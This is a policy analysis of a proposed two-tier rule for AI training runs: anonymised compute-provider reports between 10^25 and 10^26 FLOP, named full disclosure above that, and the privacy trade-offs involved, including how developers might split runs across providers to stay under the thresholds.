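# Compute thresholds that move AI training runs from anonymised reporting to full disclosure

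## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A two-tier reporting rule would keep governments informed about the development of large AI models. It would apply to training runs (the long computations that produce models) above a set number of arithmetic operations. Authorities would receive anonymised reports of runs between a lower and an upper threshold, giving each run's size but not the developer's name. For runs above the upper threshold, they would receive a full disclosure that names the developer and describes the run's size and purpose, its safety tests and its safeguards. Regulators have already used 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States to identify large runs, and these figures can serve as the two thresholds.

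### Training runs and their size

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, computers pass data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind that ends in a finished model or a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through. The first large pass over the data is called pre-training. Post-training follows it and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning.

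The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The total for a run is its training compute. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs would take longer because no cluster keeps every chip at its rated speed.

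Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They counted only the final large run, excluding staff and any other computing, and assumed that an H100, the A100's successor, rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they admit is optimistic. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running day and night for 100 days. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives about the same length for a typical frontier run (a run for one of the most capable models of its time).

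Fixed compute thresholds become less meaningful each year as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the growth for frontier systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At fourfold a year, a developer that kept pace with the frontier would go from the lower threshold to the upper one, a tenfold increase, in about 20 months.

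### Why governments want to know before release

The case for reporting starts with the harm that capable models might do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons among the possible misuses, and says more capable models will probably have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones.

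A government that waits for the product launch learns of such abilities late. Before the launch, a thief could copy the model's parameters, and the company's own staff may already be using the model. Fist, Khan and colleagues are most concerned with this internal use in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Companies use their newest models for AI research, which could speed up progress with little warning, and much of the best information about this work never leaves the company.

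Notice before a training run gives developers and officials time to prepare. Heim and Koessler give the example of security, where a developer that knows how large a run will be can protect it against theft from the first day. Officials could also use the time to arrange tests. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article published before OpenAI released GPT-5, suggested setting a threshold between the training compute of GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5, and testing every model above it for biological and cyber risks.

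*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a developer could disclose in advance: the planned start and end dates, the expected FLOP, a description of the data (for example, to what extent it includes biological sequences) and the level of capability the developer expects to reach. Some of this would go to the public and some only to trusted partners.

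Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight often relied on self-reporting, and that AI companies had growing incentives to obscure the results. Making the reports compulsory solves only part of this problem. None of the regulatory schemes reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has an independent technical way to check that the reported compute is accurate, or that developers have declared every run they should.

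### Why the trigger is compute

Any such law needs a trigger, the condition that places a model, a training run or a company under a duty. The trigger could be a test result, a number of users or, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests, a developer's yearly spending on research or computing. EU and US regulators both chose training compute because of four of its properties.

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before the run starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. It has to do this anyway to work out how long it will need tens of thousands of chips. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and user numbers are available only after release, which is too late for a rule about training.

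Compute is also a single quantity that an outsider can measure. Compute providers, which rent out the chips developers use to train their models, bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended total operations as the legal measure partly for this reason. The provider can calculate the total without seeing the model's code, data or design. Some questions remain unsettled, including whether to count post-training, and Heim and Koessler found no standard method of measurement when they wrote.

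The supply of compute is also concentrated. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run, so a regulator would have few firms to deal with. Chip supply is narrower still. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a small number of companies dominate chip design and manufacture. They contrast chips, which are physical objects, with data and algorithms, which people can copy and share. Because cost rises in step with compute, a high threshold also exempts most start-ups and university laboratories. That exemption will weaken over time, since the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, and smaller firms will become able to afford runs that only the largest firms can afford today.

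Finally, training compute has risen together with capability, which is the most important and most disputed of these properties. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

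Sastry and colleagues give a somewhat different list, which includes excludability, meaning that a government can cut a user off from chips. Excludability is important for bans and licences, but a reporting rule can work without it.

### The two tiers and the bargain between them

These properties make compute an early and cheap trigger, but a blunt one that will catch many harmless runs. Heim and Koessler conclude that such a crude measure should carry light duties and that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. They want compute to act as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study, and the results of that study to determine which safeguards a model needs. A light duty from 10^25 FLOP and a heavier one from 10^26 would follow the same logic, though Heim and Koessler do not propose anonymised reporting.

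The argument for leaving names out is that collecting the reports is itself risky. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with figures on everyone's compute would have information about the whole frontier that commercial rivals and foreign governments would very much like to steal. An official who changed jobs could also take valuable information to a competitor. Anonymous reports would be less useful to a thief, and the regulator could still use them to see how many large runs are under way, how big they are and how fast they are approaching the upper threshold.

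The government learns about many training runs with little loss of commercial secrecy, and requires names and details only for the largest. The developer of a mid-sized model reports a few figures anonymously. In exchange, it accepts that its next, bigger model may cross the upper threshold and lose that anonymity.

"Anonymised" here means that the body receiving the report does not see the customer's name. The compute provider still knows who the customer is, because it sends the bill and checks the customer's identity under know-your-customer rules. If the report replaces the name with a constant code, it is pseudonymous, and the receiving body can link several reports about the same developer. This can help it detect a large run that may have been split into several modest jobs.

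The arrangement is easiest to picture when a developer rents chips from a separate provider. But several of the largest AI companies own their data centres or have close ties to the firms that do, and Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape oversight by treating its computing as an internal matter. When a company is its own provider, no independent firm can remove its name from the report before the regulator sees it, so a two-tier rule would need another way to keep the report anonymous.

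### Where the parts come from

Named registration is the oldest part of the proposal. In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed national registries for large generative models, with a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4's size and capability. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act now requires them to notify the European Commission about models above 10^25.

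Reporting through compute providers took shape in the same months. The know-your-customer proposal of 2023 would have had providers keep records and report to government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Heim and colleagues then proposed a fuller role, in which providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers declare and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They argued that data that providers mostly have already, such as billing records and basic hardware measurements, could probably show what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it has used. They did not aim to keep customers anonymous, and saw it as an advantage that good records would connect computing jobs to real people and companies, so that investigators could trace responsibility after an incident.

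Seferis and Fist give the clearest version of anonymised reporting. They study compute structuring, which is splitting or disguising a large job so that it stays below a legal threshold. Detecting it requires comparing jobs across providers, so they propose that providers send key facts about large jobs to a central regulator, or to each other, with customer identifiers in place of legal names. They consider this technically easy, because providers already collect the information. They think the hard part is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

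Seferis and Fist also come closest to a scheme with two thresholds. The US order required a declaration at 10^26 operations, and they suggest that providers start flagging jobs at 10^24, a hundred times lower, because several flagged jobs may add up to one big run. But the lower threshold is a screening step for detecting such runs. Jobs that together pass the legal threshold go forward for inspection, and the paper does not set out a separate duty for developers between the two thresholds, or a rule for when an anonymous customer must be named.

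No published proposal appears to combine both tiers in a single rule, though some use similar numbers or language for different purposes. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends making nearly all AI research public, including algorithms and code, but keeping the models' parameters and some of the data secret. Fist and colleagues propose much less disclosure. They would require companies to publish how they manage risk but leave the publication of technical findings voluntary.

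The two-tier rule thus combines provider reporting from Heim and colleagues, the withheld name from Seferis and Fist, and named notification from existing law. With the lower line at 10^25, the rule would require less of a mid-sized developer than EU law already does, since the EU's notification at that level includes the developer's name. There is also no track record for judging the switch from anonymous to named reporting.

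The main criticism is that compute alone is too blunt a trigger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that it can be a complete solution over the longer term. New methods may need less compute or use it differently, and strict duties tied to one number would give developers a strong reason to count compute in ways that keep them below it.

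## What would each tier require, and how would a run move from one to the other?

A different firm would report in each tier, because no single firm has all the information. A compute provider can estimate a run's size from its billing records, but only the developer can say what data it used, what it expects the model to do and how its staff tested it. For runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a short report from the provider would be enough. Above 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to write a longer report under its own name.

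### The anonymised report

Seferis and Fist base their scheme on five assumptions. Few providers can host a frontier run (A1). Providers can record the main measurements of each job without reading the customer's code or data (A2), and they can verify who the customer is (A3). They can share key facts about large jobs and their owners with each other or a central regulator (A4), though so far they do this only in part. Developers will want to finish training within at most about 18 months (A5). If these assumptions hold, a provider could fill in a report with five fields: a code for the customer, the hardware, the duration, the estimated operations and the type of job.

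Each customer's code has to stay the same across providers and jobs so that the regulator can link that customer's reports. Seferis and Fist do not say who would issue the code. A public office could hand out codes after checking each company's identity, or providers could derive them from company registration numbers using a common formula. Either way, somebody could trace a code back to a company, so the strength of the anonymity depends on who can do this.

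The provider would take the hardware and duration from the booking, since it can't reserve machines without knowing how many the customer wants, with which chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge this billing information very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. The provider would add the start date and later correct the hours if the customer left early or stayed on.

To estimate the operations, the provider multiplies the chip-hours by the chips' rated speed and by the share of that speed that the job achieves. Estimates can differ widely. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% of rated speed. That is about 130 million chip-hours, more than three times the 39 million that Heim and Koessler's cost estimate implies. If providers report the hardware and chip-hours along with the total, the regulator can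 see differences that the total alone would hide, and can recalculate every provider's total on the same assumptions.

The type of job is the least certain field. Seferis and Fist would ask the customer to declare it, and the provider would accept a declaration of training without checking it. For any other job, the provider would compare three measurements with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three limits would count as training, and one above only one or two would count as "potentially training".

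Seferis and Fist set this test to produce false alarms rather than miss a run. They argue that few companies can afford frontier training, so there would be few needless inspections. Heim and colleagues are more cautious. They cite software that identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Anonymity makes such mistakes less harmful, because a false alarm about a weather simulation would reach the regulator without the customer's name.

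Providers also measure network traffic and power use, and some measure how busy each chip is. They could use these figures to classify the job without including the figures in the report.

### Who files it, and who receives it

The provider is best placed to write the report because it already has the records. An anonymous report from the developer would have to pass through a third party, and its accuracy would depend on the developer's honesty. Heim and colleagues suggest that the developer instead tell the provider what it used its computing for, such as training several small models rather than a large one, and that the provider compare this account with actual usage.

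All this depends on the provider's competence and honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds the same dependence in the US order of 2023, which assumed, without testing, that cloud companies could recognise and report the relevant training. The assumption is weakest where the provider and developer are the same company or close partners, because both then profit from fast progress. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, so they call for extra outside scrutiny and suggest a whistleblower scheme. An independent auditor might file the coded report for a developer that owns its chips, though neither they nor Seferis and Fist propose this.

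Seferis and Fist think providers may be willing to exchange reports with each other before any regulator exists. But a government would learn nothing directly from such an exchange, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could raise antitrust problems. The two-tier rule is meant to inform governments, so providers have to report to the regulator.

Heim and colleagues would have providers keep most records private and release them in response to a warrant, a regulator's request or a suspected violation. They mention large training runs as an exception, where regulators may want reports without having to request them. The lower tier would require such reports for all runs at or above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues also see value in anonymised totals, which show how demand for computing is growing. Totals would be safer to hold than reports on single runs, but a regulator could not use them to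 track a run as it approached the upper threshold.

### When linked reports pass the upper line

A developer can split a run into parts that each stay under the threshold, and linking reports is meant to reveal this. Seferis and Fist's procedure collects all the jobs listed under one customer's code that might be training, then adds up their operations over every interval between the earliest start and the latest finish. If any total reaches the legal threshold, the procedure marks the customer "to-be-inspected". It does the same if the customer is computing fast enough to train a frontier model within three to four years, even if the total is still small.

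Under this procedure, the regulator has to keep lower-tier reports for at least 18 months, because a developer might be willing to wait that long for its model. Providers must also report jobs much smaller than the runs the regulator is looking for. The two-tier rule's thresholds are only tenfold apart, compared with a hundredfold in Seferis and Fist, so the rule may also need a screening threshold below 10^25.

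Seferis and Fist do not say what an inspection consists of or what would clear a customer. The mark alone is a poor reason to release a name, because the test behind it allows false alarms. Heim and colleagues offer a gentler step, borrowed from banks, which ask clients to explain suspicious transactions. A regulator could send its question through the provider, quoting only the code, and the customer could reply the same way. The customer might show that the flagged jobs produced several unrelated models. If it had no good answer, it would have to make a full disclosure.

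### The full disclosure

Most of the upper tier's fields come from two papers. Haydn Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* covers what a developer could report in advance and is the main source for the table's middle column. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that developers would have to join before releasing a model to the public. That paper is the main source for the last column and also supplies the identity details.

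| Field | Before or during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, registration number, address and contact of the developer | Name of the model and of each version |
| Dates | Expected start and end of training | Date of release, if any |
| Training compute | Planned FLOP | Actual FLOP, including post-training, to within 10% |
| Data | Description of the data, including any biological sequences, and steps against tampering | Types of data from a fixed list; amount to within 5% |
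| Capabilities | Expected level, and any risk threshold the model may approach | Main purposes, and other major uses that came to light in development |
| Tests | Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Methods and results of the tests |
| Safeguards | How staff will watch for risks during training; physical, personnel and computer security | Protection of the parameters, data and code; monitoring after release |
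| Cluster | Location, owner, energy source and total computing power | Total computing power; name of any cloud provider |

A developer cannot complete the last column before it has a model, so full disclosure has to arrive in at least two parts. This helps the regulator, which can compare the parts. Belfield gives the example of a company that names its outside testers and the weeks they will have, and must later show whether the testers got that time.

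The regulator can also check the figures against each other. Belfield points out that training time, compute, amount of data and expected capability should be roughly proportional, and that a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. Seferis and Fist's paper includes a rule of thumb that training a model of the common transformer type takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the small unit of text or other data that the model processes. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer declared that compute and model size but only 5 trillion tokens, the data would account for only a quarter of the compute. The check is approximate, and it fails for models that use only some of their parameters at a time unless the developer reports how many are active. McKernon and colleagues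 ask for both the total and the active number.

Test results are what governments most want, but they have the fewest agreed standards. McKernon and colleagues would have the developer report the methods and results of whatever tests it had run, with no particular test required until better ones exist and the register can require them. A developer that tested little would then have little to report, so the advance statement about testers matters more.

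The papers disagree about whether developers should report the cluster's location. Belfield would include the location and owner, so that governments know where frontier runs take place and can help protect them, but would keep the details from the public where publication adds risk. McKernon and colleagues would leave the location out, since anyone who stole the register could use it to plan sabotage or espionage. They would ask for the cluster's total computing power and the name of any cloud provider. A two-tier rule would lose little by leaving the location out, because a regulator that knows the provider can ask it for the location when a specific threat arises.

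They also differ on who should see the information. McKernon and colleagues would keep the register confidential within government, though anyone could check whether a given model was on it. Belfield would consider each field separately and publish some of them. On security, for example, the public might learn only that the measures are sufficient, while the government received the details. Publication can help rivals and weaken security, but the full-disclosure tier requires only a named report to the regulator.

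A register also needs a rule for models that change. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and to submit a complete new entry when a version exceeds the largest registered version by 20% in compute, data or size. They also propose fines tied to the company's yearly turnover and a requirement that businesses using a large model check that it is on the register.

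### Three possible moments for naming the developer

A run could enter the upper tier when the developer plans it (the planning rule), when its count of operations crosses the upper threshold (the crossing rule), or when training ends (the completion rule).

The planning rule gives the most notice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists notifying the government before a frontier run as one of the duties that apply at 10^26 FLOP, and predicts that only a few companies will be capable of such runs, once or twice a year. Heim and colleagues add that the provider could enforce this duty by withholding the chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

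Advance disclosure is weak because it depends on a forecast. A developer may honestly plan a run below the threshold and then extend it because the results are good, or it may understate its plans. If it abandons a larger run halfway, it will have disclosed its name and intentions for a run that never reached 10^26. The statement about capabilities is also a forecast, and Belfield concedes that training can produce surprises.

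The form of the notice affects how early it arrives. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary of a proposed US rule, describes quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. A company that decided on a run just after filing, and started at once, would not have to report it for almost three months. That is unlikely for a run that needs a large cluster, but a duty to report before each run would close the gap. An advantage of the quarterly system is that companies with nothing to report would have had to affirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. To hide a run, a company would then have to make a false statement rather than just stay silent.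 AGORA lists the rule as not finalised.

The crossing rule relies on measured compute instead of a forecast. It covers runs that grow larger than planned and linked jobs that total more than 10^26 operations, and it exempts developers that stop before the threshold. The provider can apply it without knowing what the developer intended. But the rule requires a running count, and errors in the count change the date of disclosure. Disclosure also comes late, when most of the training is done and the model may be worth stealing.

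Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could pause a run that exceeds the compute its approvals allow. A reporting rule involves no approval, but the provider could pause the run until the developer files its report. This would put considerable pressure on the developer, because 16,000 idle chips cost about $690,000 a day at the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed.

The completion rule gives the best information, because the developer knows the actual compute total and has a finished model to test, but it gives the least warning. The end of training is also hard to define, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may continue for months after the first large pass over the data. McKernon and colleagues choose a still later point, public release, because earlier entries would be less reliable and would burden companies with paperwork for experimental models that are never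 released. They accept that a model can do harm before release, and think governments should eventually get information about development as well. Release is too late for the two-tier rule, since a company that used a model only internally would never have to name itself.

The rules work better together. A developer could declare a planned run before it starts, an undeclared run could move to full disclosure once the provider's count shows it has crossed the threshold, and the developer could file actual compute and test results at the end. This would require up to three filings per run, which is modest if only a few companies train frontier models, each once or twice a year.

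### Who may reveal the name behind a code

The developer should have the first chance to identify itself. Its full disclosure would include the code from its anonymised reports, so the regulator could link them without asking anyone. If a run crossed the upper threshold and no disclosure arrived by a fixed deadline, the provider would have to release the developer's name. It would be unwise to leave this to the provider's discretion, because the developer may be a customer worth tens of millions of dollars.

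If a run falls below the upper compute threshold, the regulator should need a reason from outside the anonymised report to seek full disclosure. It could then apply for a court order, for instance if a model from an anonymous run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is used in a cyberattack.

General inspection powers could undo this protection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log usage under verified identities and regulators inspect both the identity records and the logs. An official who had read the coded reports could match them to the logs by date and size and learn the names in a single visit. A two-tier rule would need to assign report handling and inspection to separate bodies, or forbid inspectors to pass names to the officials who handle the reports.

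If a developer has used one code for two years and then crosses the upper threshold, releasing its name also lets the regulator identify every earlier report under that code, including those on runs far below 10^26. Using a new code for each run would prevent this, but the regulator could then no longer link jobs. The rule could instead limit what officials may do with the older reports, though this protection would be purely legal because nothing in the code would enforce it.

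### A 120-day run under each rule

Suppose a developer rents a cluster that performs 10^24 FLOP a day and trains one model on it for 120 days. The run passes the lower threshold on day 10 and the upper threshold on day 100, and ends at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. As the table shows, the provider files an anonymised report at the lower threshold unless the developer has already named itself.

| Time | Planning rule | Crossing rule | Completion rule |
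|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Developer files a named declaration with planned dates, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, data, expected capabilities and a test plan. Provider sees proof of filing and releases the chips. | No filing | No filing |
| Day 10 | No filing, since the regulator has the name | Provider files an anonymised report with the code, hardware, duration, estimated operations and type of job | Provider files the same anonymised report |
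| Day 100 | Provider confirms that the run has passed 10^26 | Provider reports the crossing under the code. Developer files a named declaration. | Provider updates the anonymised report |
| Day 120 and after | Developer files actual compute and test results | Developer files actual compute and test results | Developer files the entire disclosure, with its name |

Under the planning rule, the run never appears in the anonymised tier. That tier would contain only runs that developers expect to finish between the two lines and runs that have exceeded their planned compute. Under the crossing rule, the regulator follows an unnamed run for 90 days and learns whose it is for the last 20, after five sixths of the computing is done. Under the completion rule, the regulator knows from day 100 to day 120 that a run above the upper line is under way, but not whose it is.

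Measurement error matters most for the crossing rule. McKernon and colleagues allow the count in a final report to be up to 10% too high or too low. If the provider's count could be off by that much, the recorded crossing could fall anywhere from day 91 to day 111. A crossing recorded on day 111 would leave the regulator nine days.

A test based on speed would react much sooner, because a provider knows a cluster's speed on the day it takes the booking. This cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. A developer needs only about 10^18 per second to reach 10^26 operations in three years, so Seferis and Fist's speed test would flag the customer for inspection almost at once. Some proposals for international agreements also use speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates their thresholds, including two that require licensing or monitoring from 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second.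 But speed shows only what a customer could train, and a company using the same chips to answer users' questions would also exceed the limit. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to release a customer's name, though it is a good reason to ask for a declaration.

The rules also give different results if the example changes slightly. If the developer abandons the run on day 60, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, it has already disclosed its name under the planning rule but stays anonymous under the other two. If it plans 90 days and then extends the run to 120, the planning rule alone fails to cover the run unless the developer must amend its declaration. The crossing rule applies from day 100. After day 120, the developer could use the same cluster for up to 24 more days of post-training before McKernon and colleagues' 20% margin required a complete new entry. Those 24 days amount to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more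 than twice the lower threshold, so a job that would need an anonymised report on its own could count as an update to a model already on the register.

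## Can a report on a very large training run stay anonymous?

Leaving a developer's name out of a report hides the developer's identity only if several companies could have carried out the run. Few companies can carry out very large training runs, so the date, place and size of a run may identify the developer almost as well as its name would.

The risk of identification depends on the form of the figures. An aggregate figure covers several runs, for example "seven runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP this quarter". A report on a single run can be anonymous, with no customer code, or pseudonymous, with a code that stays the same for that customer across reports. Aggregates protect developers best but give the regulator the least information, while pseudonymous reports do the opposite.

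### Counting the possible developers

Computer scientists measure this kind of protection with k-anonymity, which *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defined for tables of personal records. A table has k-anonymity if every record matches at least k−1 others on the details that also appear in outside sources. Anyone who looks up those details then finds at least k possible people. If k is 1, a record may point to a single person even without a name. Details that can single someone out in combination, such as a birth date and a postcode, form a quasi-identifier.

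Sweeney tested this on real records. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers medical data on about 135,000 state employees and their families, believing the data were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to look for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his postcode area, which was enough to find his medical records.

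For training runs, the regulator has to count developers instead of records. Sweeney assumes that each record belongs to a different person, but four identical reports could all come from one developer. The value of k can't exceed the number of developers able to carry out the run.

Suppose an anonymous report lists the start month as March, the region as northern Europe and the size as between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that only four developers, A to D, could pay for a run of that size. An outsider who follows the industry could then rule some of them out.

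| Fact | What the outsider concludes | k |
|---|---|---|
| Size band | Only A, B, C and D could pay for the run | 4 |
| Start in March | D's new cluster opened in June, so D is out | 3 |
| Northern Europe | C rents all its chips in the United States, so C is out | 2 |
| A releases a large model in September, and B releases nothing | The run was probably A's | 1 |

The last step is a guess, because B may have abandoned its run or kept the model for internal use, but it would usually be a good guess. Nobody could have prevented it when the provider filed the report. A provider that checked the report in the spring would have found two possible developers. Sweeney's method assumes that whoever releases the data knows which details appear elsewhere, but Sweeney concedes that the releaser can't always know what each recipient knows.

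The regulator also knows which provider sent the report, which can help identify the developer. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had ties to Amazon and Google. If a provider has only one customer that trains large models, its reports identify that customer even with every field blank. The same is true of a developer that trains in its own data centre.

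Anonymity should be strongest near the lower line, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million on Heim and Koessler's estimate and many firms could afford one. There are far fewer candidates near the upper line. The US Commerce Department expected the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies", according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's note *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. So a developer becomes easier to identify as its runs grow, even before it has to give its name. As computing gets cheaper, the number of candidates will rise at both lines.

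### Why linking reports weakens anonymity

The method that Seferis and Fist propose for catching split runs works only if all reports on a developer carry the same code. For example, a developer might split a run into three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and place each with a different provider. If the reports share a code, the jobs add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and cross the upper threshold. But if each report has a different code, the jobs look like mid-sized runs by three separate companies, and nobody has to make a full disclosure. Existing records would not reveal the split, because each provider holds data only on its own customers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. These data also do not cover computing that companies do on their own premises.

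But using the same code for a developer in every report makes that developer easier to identify. If one report fits developers A and B, and another fits A and C, each report has two possible authors when there are no codes. If both reports carry the same code, they came from the same developer, which must be A.

Sweeney describes a similar problem in medical data. Two tables drawn from the same patient records can each have k-anonymity with k = 2 but lose it when someone combines them. In Sweeney's example, both tables listed each patient's complaint, such as chest pain or wheezing, and matching them on that column produced records that fitted only one person. A constant customer code makes matching even easier, since its purpose is to connect reports. Every new report adds a date, region and size to the code's history, and after two years that history may fit only one company.

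Instead of using a shared code, each provider could add up its own customers' jobs. Heim and colleagues consider this fairly easy within a single company. They also argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for current models, a developer would have to split its next run across more than ten providers to keep every part below the threshold.

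The argument works for the largest runs. If there are at most nine suitable providers and each handles less than 10^26 FLOP for a customer, the customer's total stays below 9 × 10^26. A run of that size or more would therefore bring at least one provider's count to 10^26. But a developer could hide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 by splitting it between two providers. Separate counts would miss many of the runs just above the upper threshold, where the change from anonymous reporting to full disclosure is meant to happen.

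### Wider bands and later reports

A regulator could make the reports vaguer by replacing exact sizes with wide bands that fit more developers. The EU already uses bands in the public summaries of training data that its AI Act requires. Providers of general-purpose models choose one of three bands for their text data: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

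Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* collects summaries for eleven models from seven providers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were in the top band for amount of training data, as was SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The bands don't measure compute, and the summaries name their providers, so they don't test anonymity. But the summaries suggest that a band wide enough to hide a company's identity can also hide the differences a regulator wants to see, and that fixed bands go out of date as models grow.

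Wide bands also make it hard to add up runs. If all sizes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP formed one band, three reports under the same code could total anything from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator could not tell whether the developer's total had crossed the upper threshold.

Delaying the reports is of limited use. A report that arrives six months late reveals less about a company's current plans, but by then the company may have released the model, which makes the report easier to match to the company. The delay also removes the regulator's warning time, since a typical frontier run would end before the report arrived.

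### Totals instead of single reports

Aggregation hides individual runs better, and statistical offices have long relied on it. These offices commonly withhold a figure when too few firms contribute to it. If a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

Under its *Confidentiality Policy*, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics disguises or suppresses data in its tables. When it releases individual survey responses, it removes names, alters unusual values such as very high incomes, and identifies only areas with at least 100,000 people.

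These methods work well for large populations, but with four developers, a table by month and region would be mostly blank, and a national quarterly total might be the only safe figure. Even totals can leak information over time. If the year's running total rises by 6 × 10^25 FLOP between two monthly bulletins and only one run has finished, readers learn that run's size.

Another difference is that a statistical office often knows which firm supplied which figure and hides this from its readers, whereas the lower tier is supposed to hide the firm from the regulator that receives the report. Official statistics are therefore a good model for what the regulator might publish, but not for what providers should send it.

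### A third party that holds the names

An independent body, rather than the regulator, could link reports about the same developer. Providers would send it exact figures with customers' names, and it would add up the compute used in each developer's jobs. It would pass individual reports to the regulator, with sizes given in wide bands and no code that stays the same across a developer's reports. If a developer's total crossed the upper threshold, the body would alert the regulator, and the developer would then have to make a full disclosure.

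This removes much of the conflict, because the regulator no longer needs a code that connects the reports. It could still guess who was behind a single report, but it could not easily combine clues from several. The drawback is that a new body would hold a complete list of who trained what, which would attract thieves. Heim and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which providers exchange information through a system that protects confidentiality.

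American aviation has used a third party for decades. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The pilots' union had insisted that the regulator not receive the reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

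Under the procedure in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report has a strip with the sender's identity, which NASA staff can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to the sender as a receipt and keep no copy. They also delete other details that could identify people and, according to a NASA (2021) briefing, companies. AOPA notes that the published version may call an airport "ZZZ". NASA says it has collected more than 1.4 million reports since 1976 without ever revealing who sent one.

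This record is good evidence that a separate body can keep names from a regulator for a long time. ASRS even has an exception similar to the move to full disclosure: NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the sender's identity attached. But NASA can make that decision from a single report, before it returns the identity strip. Afterwards it has no record of who sent the report, so it can't link five reports by the same pilot. A third party for training runs would have to keep the names for at least 18 months to add up a developer's jobs.

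Aviation also has far more possible senders, and its reports often remain useful without identifying details. Readers can still learn from a near miss caused by confusing radio instructions when the airport's name is replaced with "ZZZ". But the size and date of a training run are the information the regulator wants.

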